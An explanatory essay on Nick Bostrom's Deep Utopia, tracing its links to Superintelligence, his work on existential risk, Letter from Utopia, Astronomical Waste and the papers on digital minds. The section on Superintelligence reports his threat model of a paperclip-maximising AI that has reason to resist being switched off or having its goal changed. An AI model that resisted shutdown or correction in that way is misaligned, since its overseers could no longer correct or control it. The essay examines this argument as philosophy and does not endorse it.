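# Deep Utopia's place in Nick Bostrom's work after Superintelligence

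## What Deep Utopia asks, and what Bostrom had written before it

*Deep Utopia* (2024) is a book by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who was a professor at Oxford until that year. His best-known earlier book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is about how advanced AI could go wrong. He uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. *Deep Utopia* supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth and technical power it brings. Machines could then do everything that people now do for a practical reason. Bostrom asks what would be left for people to do and what would give their lives value.

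In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom explained why he finds this hard. All humans so far have lived among practical necessities, from earning the rent to brushing their teeth. He compares these to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. Without these necessities, people might turn into "contented pleasure blobs", or something else might still give their lives structure. Bostrom thinks a very good existence is possible in such a world, though it might require people to give up or rethink some of their values. He also told his interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, that he was not trying to sell utopia.

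*Deep Utopia* assumes that people have solved the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and the governance problem (keeping people from using obedient AI for war or oppression). It also assumes that societies have worked out how to treat digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and may matter morally. Bostrom makes these assumptions so that he can ask "What then?", but he adds that most of our time should still go into getting there. Daniel S. Smith, in the blog review *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, objects that Bostrom mostly neglects class relations, and asks for whom the utopia would be. Bostrom's premise of good government assumes that this problem has been solved, so the book will not satisfy readers who think the main difficulty is how to divide the gains.

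### A week of lectures

Each chapter is one day of a week in which an older, fictional Bostrom lectures at a university. Three friends, Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix, slip into the hall and discuss the lectures afterwards, often at the public baths. Students interrupt, the lights fail, and a fire alarm goes off. The lecturer gives out handouts and assigns readings, which Bostrom wrote for the book. One is a series of letters from a fox who wants to improve life for the woodland animals. In another, a very rich man leaves his fortune to his space heater, and the trustees, unsure how to benefit a heater, end up making it intelligent. The reviewer Calum Chace points out that the dean stops the final lecture before the lecturer has settled what the meaning of life is.

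*Deep Utopia* has no central thesis. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that he designed the book as an experience that would put readers in a position to think for themselves. He hopes that if an AI lab or a government one day has to decide what it wants from the future, its members will have read something of the kind first. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, called the format a worthwhile but not wholly successful experiment. He notes that Bostrom opens with two reasons for caring about the subject. Civilisation may be nearing a point where it must choose what future it wants, and extreme cases can work as a "philosophical particle accelerator" that separates our values into their elements. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never returns to either reason and ends the book without a conclusion about what the discussion has achieved.

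The format also makes the book awkward to compare with Bostrom's other work, because many of its sentences come from a fictional lecturer trying out an idea or a student who doubts it. Bostrom's interviews are often better evidence of what he himself believes.

### Solved worlds and plastic worlds

Bostrom's terms build on one another. Technological maturity is the condition in which productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. A solved world is a well-governed world at technological maturity, where people and their machines have solved practical problems as far as possible. In a plastic world, people can also reshape human nature, body and mind, at will. In the post-instrumental condition, no practical purpose requires human effort.

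Even in a "solved" world, some people would not get everything they want. Bostrom's example is two billionaires who each want to own the longest yacht in the world. No amount of growth can satisfy both. Chace finds the assumption of a solved world implausible, since every problem solved in the past has revealed several new ones. That may well continue, but Bostrom can allow for new problems as long as machines are better than people at dealing with them.

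Smith describes the sequence of utopias Bostrom uses to approach this state. It begins with a society that has better laws and culture, then adds material abundance, then freedom from work. Smith remarks that Bill Gates already has freedom from work but still has to brush his teeth. In a post-instrumental utopia he wouldn't have to do even that, and in a plastic utopia he could also change his own mental states.

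### Shallow and deep redundancy

Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work only. It could happen even if people still wanted more money, because employers would have no reason to hire a person when a machine could do the job better for less money. Chace reports some exceptions from the book, such as jobs where the customer wants a conscious being to do the work, though conscious machines could take those too. History is only a weak guide here. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a century people would scarcely need to work, and Bostrom roughly estimates that they now work perhaps a quarter less. They have used most of the productivity gains to consume more, often to compete for status.

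Bostrom regards shallow redundancy as a fairly superficial problem. According to Hammerton, Bostrom's remedy is a culture of leisure in which education prepares people for conversation, sport, art, nature and games instead of employment.

Deep redundancy means that nearly all human effort, including work on private projects, loses its practical purpose.

Exercise is the first example. Under shallow redundancy, the fitness instructor loses a job, but the client still has to run to get fit, because a robot's running would not make the client fit. Bostrom therefore imagines tiny machines that condition the body during sleep, so that running gives the client nothing they would not have had anyway.

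Much the same argument applies to study. An AI's knowledge of Greek doesn't pass to its owner, so anyone who wants to know Greek still has to learn it. Bostrom supposes that an AI could put the language in by editing the brain directly. People could then know Greek at once, without years of studying grammar. This case is more speculative than exercise, and Bostrom includes a five-page handout on whether such editing could work. If it could not, people would still have a practical reason to study, even after they no longer had one to exercise.

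In both cases the benefit is a change in the person who makes the effort, so it can only be supplied by technology that alters people, not by ordinary automation. Deep redundancy therefore depends on the plastic world, or at least on much of it. If robots were perfect but humans could not be altered, people would lose their jobs and still have many of their chores and ambitions.

The cases also show that deep redundancy leaves some reasons for acting intact. Someone who runs because she likes running loses nothing to the machines, since she never ran for the result. Chace's description of deep redundancy as a state in which no task is worth undertaking, pastimes included, is therefore too strong. Deep redundancy removes only reasons of the form "I must do this in order to get that". Bostrom spends most of the book trying to find out how much of a good life rests on such reasons.

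### The danger argument of *Superintelligence*

Ten years earlier, Bostrom had considered the same kind of machine and reached a much darker conclusion. The publisher's summary of his *Superintelligence* (2014) says that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that ours would depend in the same way on a machine that surpassed us in general intelligence. Nothing guarantees that such a machine would share our aims. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom had argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. He added in a 2014 interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, that most final goals would lead a sufficiently capable agent to destroy humanity, because they involve sub-goals incompatible with human survival. His example is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. It has a reason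 to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would mean fewer paperclips, and it has a use for the atoms in their bodies. People can act first because they build the machine, but as Reason's review, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, summarised the point, they get only one chance to give it the right values.

The step in this argument that leads towards *Deep Utopia* is the choice of the machine's final goal. Bostrom said in the 2014 interview that a big part of the challenge is to identify a goal that would truly benefit humanity. Whoever sets that goal needs some idea of what a good outcome is, or a way of finding out. In *Superintelligence* he favoured "indirect normativity", in which the builders give the machine a procedure for working out what people would want on reflection, instead of specifying the good outcome themselves. He therefore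 did not need to say much about what living in that outcome would be like.

### Existential risk and technological maturity

Bostrom told the same interviewer that superintelligence poses existential risks, and he mentioned human extinction and the destruction of our long-term potential. Both had been part of his definition of existential risk since 2002. "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future, and divides such risks into four classes.

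| Class | Does humanity reach technological maturity? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Humanity dies out first |
| Permanent stagnation | No | Humanity survives, but it collapses for good, levels off, or goes through endless cycles of collapse and recovery |
| Flawed realisation | Yes | Humanity gets there in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed |
| Subsequent ruination | Yes | Humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good |

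Bostrom's 2013 scheme uses technological maturity as its standard throughout. He defines it, as he still does in *Deep Utopia*, as productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He says a civilisation at that level could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, modify and enhance human biology, and create emulated brains and artificial minds. He argues that permanently losing the chance of this would be enormously bad, even if people went on living comfortably on Earth. Eleven years before *Deep Utopia* made technological maturity its setting, Bostrom already treated it as something a catastrophe could prevent humanity from reaching, and already included the reshaping of human nature in it. An earlier version of the scheme, in a 2002 paper, used the attainment of "posthumanity" as its standard instead.

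The class of flawed realisation is the most relevant to Deep Utopia. Bostrom's examples include a future in which machines without any conscious experience replace human beings, leaving a technologically advanced civilisation that contains almost nothing of value. A solved world whose inhabitants had empty lives would arguably belong in the same class, if nobody could fix it. Distinguishing such a future from a success requires knowing what a good life at technological maturity would consist of. Bostrom conceded in 2013 that we may not yet know which outcomes would count as a great win for humanity. He concluded that we should keep our options open, but did not try to identify those outcomes.

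### The works in order

The writings that matter most for the comparison span 23 years. Most of the dates are from Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*.

- 2003: "Astronomical Waste", on the value lost while the resources of space go unused.
- 2008: "Letter from Utopia", a short literary piece in the voice of a future being.
- 2012: "The Superintelligent Will", on intelligence and goals.
- 2013: "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority".
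- 2014: *Superintelligence*.
- 2019: "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", on inventions that could devastate civilisation unless the world changes how it governs itself.
- 2021: "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", with Carl Shulman.
- 2022: "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society", also with Shulman.
- 2024: *Deep Utopia*, which came out on 27 March.
- 2026: a paper on when to build superintelligence, given that people now alive will otherwise die.

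For most of this time Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group he founded in 2005. According to the institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, less than three weeks after *Deep Utopia* appeared. Steven Levy's 2026 interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, still introduces Bostrom as the institute's leader. Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded.

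## The good life in "Letter from Utopia" and in Deep Utopia

In his papers on risk, Bostrom wrote little about daily life in a good future, but he described it elsewhere. His *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is a seven-page piece of fiction he drafted in about 2006 and was still revising in 2020. In it, a possible future version of the reader writes to the present one and asks for help coming into existence.

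### A letter and an essay from 2008

The future self begins by reminding the reader of the best moment of their life, perhaps a triumph shared with friends or a conversation on a terrace at night. Such moments fade within the hour because humans "are not built for lasting bliss". The future self says life in Utopia is as far above them as the sun is above the word "sun" written in yellow ink. To get there, people have to change their physical condition through technology, since wishing, meditation and acts of parliament won't work. Bostrom divides this change into three transformations.

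The first is to secure life. The future self says that seventy years is too short for a soul to mature, so people should cure the diseases that kill early, then attack ageing, and eventually move their minds into something more durable than a body. The second is to expand cognition, which includes humour, music and eroticism as well as intelligence. A species without an ear for music would not know what it lacked, and humans may lack other things of value without knowing it. The third is to elevate well-being. The future self says little about the worst suffering, since everyone already knows that relieving it is urgent, and speaks of an "upside imperative" to make possible enjoyments that nobody has yet had.

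The future self also warns that emotions have functions, so people who carelessly weed out the painful ones may damage the rest. They should go easy on "paradise-engineering" until they are wise enough to do it well. When the reader objects that the quest for utopia has been a dangerous folly, the future self half agrees, fears that the quest will "bring out the worst in you", and recommends turning back at the first smell of burning wings. The future self offers no blueprint and denies that Utopia is a place or a form of society.

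An early draft, quoted in the blog post *Letter from Utopia* (2007), describes the reader's task as self-transformation, or growing up. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defends the same idea with philosophical arguments. Bostrom calls someone posthuman if they have at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. The three capacities he discusses, healthspan, cognition and emotion, match the three transformations. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very worthwhile, and that becoming posthuman in some way could be good for most people now alive.

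To support the first thesis, Bostrom relies mainly on the people best placed to judge. Musically gifted people seem at least as keen to improve their musical ability as people with less talent, though he admits this evidence is anecdotal. Old people usually want to go on living, and he cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% of whom would not give up any time in their current health for a shorter life in excellent health. He also argues that posthumans could live in far more ways than humans can, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the human range already held all the best ones. It presumably doesn't hold all the worst ones either, and Bostrom grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched, claiming only that some would be very good.

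The second thesis needs a separate argument. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, but Bloggs gains nothing by turning into Haydn if Bloggs ceases to exist on the way. Bostrom replies that a person could become posthuman gradually and by choice, keeping their memories and many of their relationships. Children change about as much when they grow up, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for them. He allows that the change might still be bad for Mr Bloggs, all things considered, if he is devoted to Mrs Bloggs and one of her most central preferences is that he not become posthuman.

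### What changes in 2024

The essay sketches a posthuman life in which you have just turned 170, have invented new art forms, and listen to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak. You also help people who have suffered misfortune, and you belong to a large organisation that works to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

In the solved world of *Deep Utopia*, machines would help the unfortunate and protect the animals better than you could, so the 170-year-old would still have the music and the games but no useful work. Bostrom defended utopia in 2008 against people who doubted it was desirable, whereas in 2024 he assumes people have reached it and asks which values survive there. His method has changed less than his question, since in the essay he had already set aside feasibility, cost, risk and the effects on society to ask only whether the life would be good.

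### Pleasure and the content of experience

Talking to Clearer Thinking, Bostrom built up his answer in layers. He first set aside the removal of present suffering, though he thought it might be reason enough to want such a world. He does the same in the book, where the lecturer calls the reduction of suffering a criterion of "possibly paramount" importance, in a passage quoted in a Goodreads review.

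The first layer is pleasure, which Bostrom calls intellectually uninteresting but possibly "the most important single thing". He thinks people dismiss it too easily because they picture drug addicts, and that many would change their minds if they could sample what a mature technology could provide. But a drug that made its users approve of it would also change their minds, so a change of mind after sampling would show that the pleasure was strong without showing that a life filled with it was good.

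He then adds what he calls experience texture, the content the pleasure attaches to. People could delight in beauty, in understanding a truth or in admiring goodness, as believers do in some traditional pictures of heaven. With enhanced minds, they could feel this delight much more intensely than anyone can now.

A very long life might exhaust the things worth contemplating. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, quotes Bostrom's reply that some values renew themselves. A few decades of study might use up what a person can learn from Shakespeare, but the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. Bostrom also distinguishes boredom from boringness, using the example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer has rewired his brain so that he exults in carving chair legs, even after hundreds of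 thousands of them. His life is boring even though he never feels bored. People in a plastic world could also abolish boredom and still lead boring lives, which is why Bostrom cares about the content of experience as well as how pleasant it is.

### Artificial purpose

So far the inhabitants only enjoy and contemplate things. To give them something to do, Bostrom turns to games. A golfer's goal is to get a ball into 18 holes using only a golf club, so dropping it in by hand would be easier but wouldn't achieve the goal. People in a solved world could likewise choose goals that restrict how they can be reached, so that asking a machine to do the job wouldn't count. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, credits the idea to Bernard Suits, who defined games as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Lederman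 prefers the name "artificial projects", because the definition also covers the race to the South Pole.

Alexander doubts that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from a person's genes and regimen exactly how much they would lift in two years, the result would be known before the contest. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would win. This is a good objection to competitions, but it applies less to challenges that people set themselves. Most marathon runners know they will not win, and people still climb Everest although they could hire a helicopter to the summit.

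Alexander is more enthusiastic about zones where utopia is suspended and no machine will rescue a climber who falls, an idea Bostrom mentions only in passing. But he notes that a fallen climber might shout that they regret the choice and want to be saved, and a society would have to decide beforehand whether to honor that request.

### Purposes that come from other people

Some people will find golf too arbitrary to supply a purpose worth having, so Bostrom looks for purposes that a person does not simply make up. In his simplest case, A wants B's preferences to be satisfied, and B wants A to do a certain thing personally. This gives A a real purpose that no machine can carry out for A, because B wants A to be the one who does it. The case has the same structure as the marriage of Mr and Mrs Bloggs, in which one person's wish about the other was a reason against becoming posthuman. In *Deep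 Utopia*, such wishes are among the few things that can still make a person's own effort necessary.

One friend could even adopt a preference to give the other something to do. Bostrom admitted to Clearer Thinking that the bare case is "a bit hokey", and Alexander calls it gimmicky. In Alexander's version, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. Such a purpose seems artificial in much the same way as the goals in golf, since one person created the need only so that another could meet it.

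Bostrom's examples from traditions are better. A community that built robots to perform its rituals would not be continuing its tradition, because the tradition requires the community's members to take part. Alexander adds the case of a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. She did not form that wish to keep them busy, and only they can fulfil it. Bostrom touched on this earlier in the Letter, where the future self defines imperfection in Utopia as the way its people honour "the traditions and wishes of the past".

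Living people in a plastic world are a harder case than dead grandmothers because they could edit their own preferences. If B's wish became a burden to A, B could delete it. The purposes that people give one another would last only as long as people chose to keep wanting things from each other. These purposes would be less solid than the need to feed a hungry child, but they wouldn't be worthless, since friends today also keep up expectations that they could drop.

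Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, reports Bostrom's argument that if an AI nanny would raise a child better, parents who did the work themselves would be doing some harm. Lederman is unsure. Much of the work of care meets small needs, and he suggests that the value people get from helping one another might outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better. His reply applies better to tasks like changing nappies than to the sort of failing Bostrom has in mind, such as losing one's temper with a child.

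### Quiet values

The last layer is the most speculative. Bostrom thinks that pain, injustice and the need to earn a living may hide many subtler reasons for acting, as the sun hides the stars by day. He calls these reasons quiet values. His examples include honouring ancestors, keeping up traditions, and giving one's life or relationships a beautiful shape. The value of such things often depends partly on who does them and how, so people could not hand them over to machines.

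He adds that people in a solved world should give these quiet values more weight than we do, just as pupils widen at night. A Goodreads reviewer objects that "wasted motion is still just wasted motion". The reviewer accepts that people might notice more of what is valuable once emergencies are over, but not that they should lower their standards for what counts as valuable. If quiet values are already important, Bostrom needs only the claim that people might notice them more. But if they are minor, a life built entirely on them would show how little was left to do.

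### Metz's theory of meaning

A person could have all of this and still ask what the point of their life was. Bostrom examines this question through the work of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. Metz starts from generosity, enquiry and creativity as examples of what makes a life meaningful. He argues that in all three, a person directs their reason in a positive way towards fundamental conditions of human existence, meaning conditions responsible for much else about human life. The critical review *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life* quotes his full statement from 2013, in which he adds that a life has more meaning if its worse parts cause better ones later, in a compelling and ideally original story.

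A solved world undermines all three examples, because nobody needs anyone's generosity, and machines have made the important discoveries and produce the best art. As Hammerton explains the exchange, Bostrom concedes that such a life would lack something crucial on Metz's theory, which says a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. But people could still direct themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and they would have better opportunities to do so than we have. Bostrom asks why this would not be enough.

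Iddo Landau had criticized Metz from the opposite direction. *Conceptualizing great meaning in life* calls Metz's theory too broad because it implies that merely understanding Einstein or Darwin could make a life highly meaningful. Landau's counterexample is close to the solution Bostrom needs, so readers who share his objection will want to know what an admirer of goodness has that someone who understands Darwin lacks.

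Bostrom's own theory is "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Another reader's review on Goodreads gives the definition, under which a purpose is the meaning of someone's life if and only if it meets three conditions:

- The purpose is encompassing for that person, so that it takes up a large part of their life.
- The person has strong reason to embrace it.
- That reason comes from outside the person's mundane existence.

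Golf would normally fail the third condition, even if it filled a life, while a believer's service to God could meet all three. The definition does not require anyone to produce any good, so a machine's ability to produce more would not affect a life's meaning. The theory also excludes a good deal and fits the way many religious people talk about their lives, so Bostrom has not broadened the word just to make utopia qualify. It is uncertain whether any reasons of the third kind exist, but that is as uncertain today as it would be in utopia.

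However, many people who fear redundancy fear that nobody will need them. A doctor may find meaning in knowing that her patients would die without her. Once machines cure them, she can still love the good, and if that love fills her life and has the right source, Bostrom can call her life meaningful. But she has still lost what she was afraid of losing, so in her case the theory redefines meaning more than it preserves it. Lederman addresses her complaint more directly. He counts serving other people's needs as good in itself and treats its end as a real loss that people might reasonably grieve, even in a world that was better overall.

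Hammerton finds Bostrom's theory plausible but points out that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals. The doctor, or anyone else who agrees with Metz that meaning involves producing something of value, therefore has little reason to switch to Bostrom's theory.

Bostrom has a second defence, which would hold even if his theory of meaning failed. Lives in a solved world might have less meaning but so much beauty and pleasure that they would be better overall. Hammerton replies that this requires an account of how to weigh one kind of value against another, and that Bostrom does not supply one. Lederman judges that love, friendship and new art would more than make up for the loss of needed work, but he doesn't explain how to weigh them either. A rough judgement may be enough for people who think all these goods can be traded against one another, but it won't persuade someone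 who thinks that no amount of delight makes up for being useless.

### Whose utopia, and how vivid

Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, finds it hard to care about the question. In a future with vastly more capable creatures, he would rather know what they would do than what a creature like himself might do among them. He also doubts that even people at our level of ability would still share the values of Bostrom, whom he groups with left-wing academics in rich Western countries. He notes that Bostrom says little about honour or about having vast numbers of descendants. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* adds that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. The reviewer wonders why Bostrom mentions this only briefly when it seems stronger than his main arguments.

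Hanson's first complaint would apply less to the Letter, whose narrator has read all our libraries in an instant and feels things for which humans have no words. In *Deep Utopia* Bostrom mostly keeps to people with recognisably human worries. Davis finds this odd in a founder of the transhumanist movement, since anyone who lived to see such a world would want to change. But this focus makes the book's question more pressing, because losing purpose matters only to beings who still want it.

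The Letter is also more vivid than the book. Chace finds it frustrating that a book meant to relieve some of the gloom about AI describes so little of the upside, when Bostrom had shown in 2008 that he could describe it. Alexander wanted stories set in utopia, but the book's stories are about a fox and a space heater. He considers this an important failure, because a story would test whether outsiders could recognise such lives as happy and meaningful, and after finishing the book he was not sure that he could write one. The Letter would not pass his test either, because it conveys how good life in Utopia feels but does not tell a story.

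Bostrom answers the demand for a more attractive picture by saying that he meant to prepare people to choose a future, not to persuade them to choose a particular one. He told Clearer Thinking that he worries they would otherwise fall back on a stock idea, or on whatever their brain chemistry happened to favour that day. He thinks their answer may depend heavily on their initial attitude, and he hopes to encourage generosity, open-mindedness and a certain playfulness, and to supply some concepts. This is a fair reply to Chace, since a seductive picture might close the discussion too early. It is a weaker reply to Hammerton, because Bostrom gives people little help in weighing a future rich in pleasure against one in which humans are still needed.

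## The cosmic endowment, digital minds and the value of the long-run future

The value of a good future may depend on how many people live in it as well as on how well each of them lives. Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that the number of people matters. The paper opens with suns heating empty rooms and energy vanishing into black holes, resources that an advanced civilisation could have used to support people with worthwhile lives. Bostrom later used the term "cosmic endowment" for everything that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use.

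### Why safety comes before speed

The 2003 argument has four premises.

1. The resources of other stars could support vast numbers of people.
2. Their lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that ordinary lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to spread between galaxies could presumably do at least as well.
3. Each worthwhile life adds value, however many others there are and whenever it takes place.
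4. Stars burn whether or not anybody uses them, so delay wastes part of what they could have supported, and extinction wastes all of it.

Bostrom applied this to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, which he estimated has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion biological humans could live around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. He also considered human minds run on computers, assuming that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that each mind needs 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ minds at once, and every second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ lives.

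Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources stay usable for one billion years, a ten-million-year delay loses 1% of their value, and if they last longer, it loses less. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 1% of the total value, so it would justify a delay of at least ten million years. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of the value, and a very small gain in safety would make up for it.

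The number of possible lives cancels out of the comparison between safety and speed. Even if Bostrom's population figures were a trillion times too high, safety would still rank above speed, as long as the resources lasted. The large numbers matter only in comparisons between existential risk and other causes, such as poverty.

Bostrom addressed the paper to utilitarians, but he thought many other people should accept its conclusion. They could value friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty instead of pleasure, as long as they agreed that at least a large part of what they valued kept adding up as the population grew, and that good things do not matter much less because they happen later.

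The conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect people who already exist. If nobody now alive will benefit from settling space, extinction is bad mainly because it shortens about six billion lives (the population in 2003) by some 40 years each. Bostrom ranked that with world poverty and disease, as very important but not overriding. However, he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people alive today would survive to enjoy the benefits, perhaps because medicine had stopped ageing. Those people would need the technology to be safe and to arrive before they died, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance speed against safety. Bostrom returned to that trade-off in his 2026 paper on timing.

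### The estimates in *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the calculation from one supercluster to the whole reachable universe. In the passage, reproduced in the LessWrong post *How big is the cosmic endowment*, self-replicating probes travelling at between 50% and 99% of the speed of light could reach a limited number of stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest too far away. Pablo (2022), in an Effective Altruism Forum entry, puts the number at roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰.

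| How people live | Main assumptions | Possible lives |
|---|---|---|
| On planets | One star in ten has a habitable planet, with a billion people on it for a billion years | 10³⁵ |
| In space habitats | People build huge rotating cylinders and live on the inside | 10⁴³ |
| As emulated brains | Computers capture most of the energy of the stars | 10⁵⁸ |

Bostrom reached the last figure by estimating that the stars could power about 10⁸⁵ computer operations over their lifetimes. Emulating one human life for a hundred years would take about 10²⁷ operations, so the stars could support about 10⁵⁸ such lives. He called this a lower bound, since a civilisation might use more efficient computers or wait until the universe was colder. But he also assumed that no other civilisation had a claim on the same stars.

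In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked readers to picture all the happiness of one future life as a single teardrop of joy. The tears from all such lives would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia, and he added that it is really important to make sure they are tears of joy. He ends the book by saying that our principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular perspective, is to reduce existential risk and reach a "compassionate and jubilant use" of the cosmic endowment.

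Emulated brains raise the estimate by a factor of a million billion, from 10⁴³ to 10⁵⁸. Nearly all of the larger figure therefore counts only if digital minds matter morally. If emulations had no experiences and no other claim to moral concern, running them would add no moral value. If emulations did matter and their owners treated them badly, the result could be suffering on a vast scale.

Even if digital minds do matter, the figures are easy to misread. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold*, points out that Bostrom counted the lives that could exist, not the number we should expect. Newberry expects about 10³⁰, far below 10⁵⁸ but still enormous. Even if people never left Earth, he would expect at least 100 trillion more lives, based on 11 billion lives a century for a million years. A commenter on the LessWrong post worries that Bostrom counts separate, human-like individuals,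 when a future society might resemble a swarm whose members have no clear individual identity; nobody knows how many human lives such a swarm would be worth.

*Deep Utopia* keeps this astronomical scale, but Bostrom now asks whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. He also raises Malthus's problem, that a population might grow until each person had little more than they needed to survive. In 2003 he treated more people simply as more value, but in *Deep Utopia* a larger population may also make each life poorer or less distinctive.

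### Why digital minds might gain more from resources

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, drafted in 2020 and published in 2021, Shulman and Bostrom considered what would happen if some digital minds could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can. They called such a mind a super-beneficiary, and used "super-patient" for a mind whose interests would count for more than a human's even if they were no stronger.

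"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which digital minds might get more well-being from resources than humans do. Some apply on almost any theory of well-being. Software is easy to copy, so a population that would take humans centuries to produce could appear within a fraction of one lifetime. Digital minds would not need houses, food or medicine. They could also think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than humans, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

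Other ways depend on what makes a life go well, and pleasure is one candidate. Shulman and Bostrom argued from evolution that human pleasures may be weaker than they need to be. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having offspring, while no single meal or mating improves that chance nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and engineers would not have to copy that imbalance in digital minds.

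If well-being means getting what you want, engineers could make minds whose wants are trivially easy to satisfy. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. This example is also a reason to doubt that getting what you want is enough for well-being. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls Peer's life of carving chair legs boring even though Peer loves it, and a mind content with fourteen stars has even less in its life.

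*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates two claims. A super-beneficiary is an individual who benefits to an unusual degree, but rapid copying produces many individuals, each of whom may benefit only as much as a human. The objection is correct about the definition but makes less difference to the practical problem, since a thousand ordinary claims on the same food or energy can outweigh one human claim, just as a single very strong claim can.

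Shulman and Bostrom illustrated the problem with a universal basic income. If digital minds had an equal right to the payments and kept multiplying, each payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live on. If the government instead tried to provide equal benefits, the money that supports a digital mind for a year might support a human for only a day. Voting raises a similar problem, because a group that can copy itself can become the majority.

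### A small share for humans

To show that humans and super-beneficiaries need not be in conflict, Shulman and Bostrom compared three ways of dividing resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 0.01% to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, would find the third option about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom thought ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves.

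The split works because humans benefit less and less from extra wealth. If 10²⁰ stars were within reach, 0.01% of them would be 10¹⁶, or more than a million stars for each person now alive. Few people would notice the difference between that and ten billion stars each.

Making the arrangement last is harder. Digital minds would soon outnumber humans and run much faster, and humans would have no obvious way to enforce it. Shulman and Bostrom suggested creating a large majority of happy digital minds who would want to uphold it. But they recognised that designing loyal minds might be wrong, for reasons similar to those that would alarm most people if parents genetically engineered their children to respect the property of the old. They were more comfortable with limits on copying digital minds, since governments would surely restrict human reproduction too if people could make a baby every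 few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

Bostrom and Shulman discussed the rules for a society that includes digital minds in more detail in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), first released in 2022. They offered the propositions tentatively and did not endorse them all. They proposed that a computer running the right processes could be conscious, and that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be. They thought it was not obvious whether present or near-term AIs were conscious to any degree. They also proposed that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of silicon or came from a factory. Treating them identically may still be wrong, because their needs can differ.

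Bostrom and Shulman proposed that an AI that can give informed consent should not have to work without it. They did not consider consent enough protection, since a developer could build a mind to agree to anything, and one very compliant mind could copy itself into an exploited underclass. They therefore said that people should try not to create minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created. Society would also need some power to inspect private computers to prevent hidden abuse. They suggested a digital inspector that would report any crime it found and then erase its memory of everything else.

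They also proposed saving copies of early AIs. Developers may have to restrict these systems for everyone's safety before anyone knows what the systems are owed, and a saved copy would let a later, richer society compensate them.

### ThermoRex and the humans of *Deep Utopia*

*Deep Utopia* includes little of this detail, and Bostrom assumes in it that societies have already worked out how to treat digital minds. Davis's complaint in Arena Magazine about the book's focus on humans applies here too, because she expects non-biological minds and other new forms of life to be most of such a world's population.

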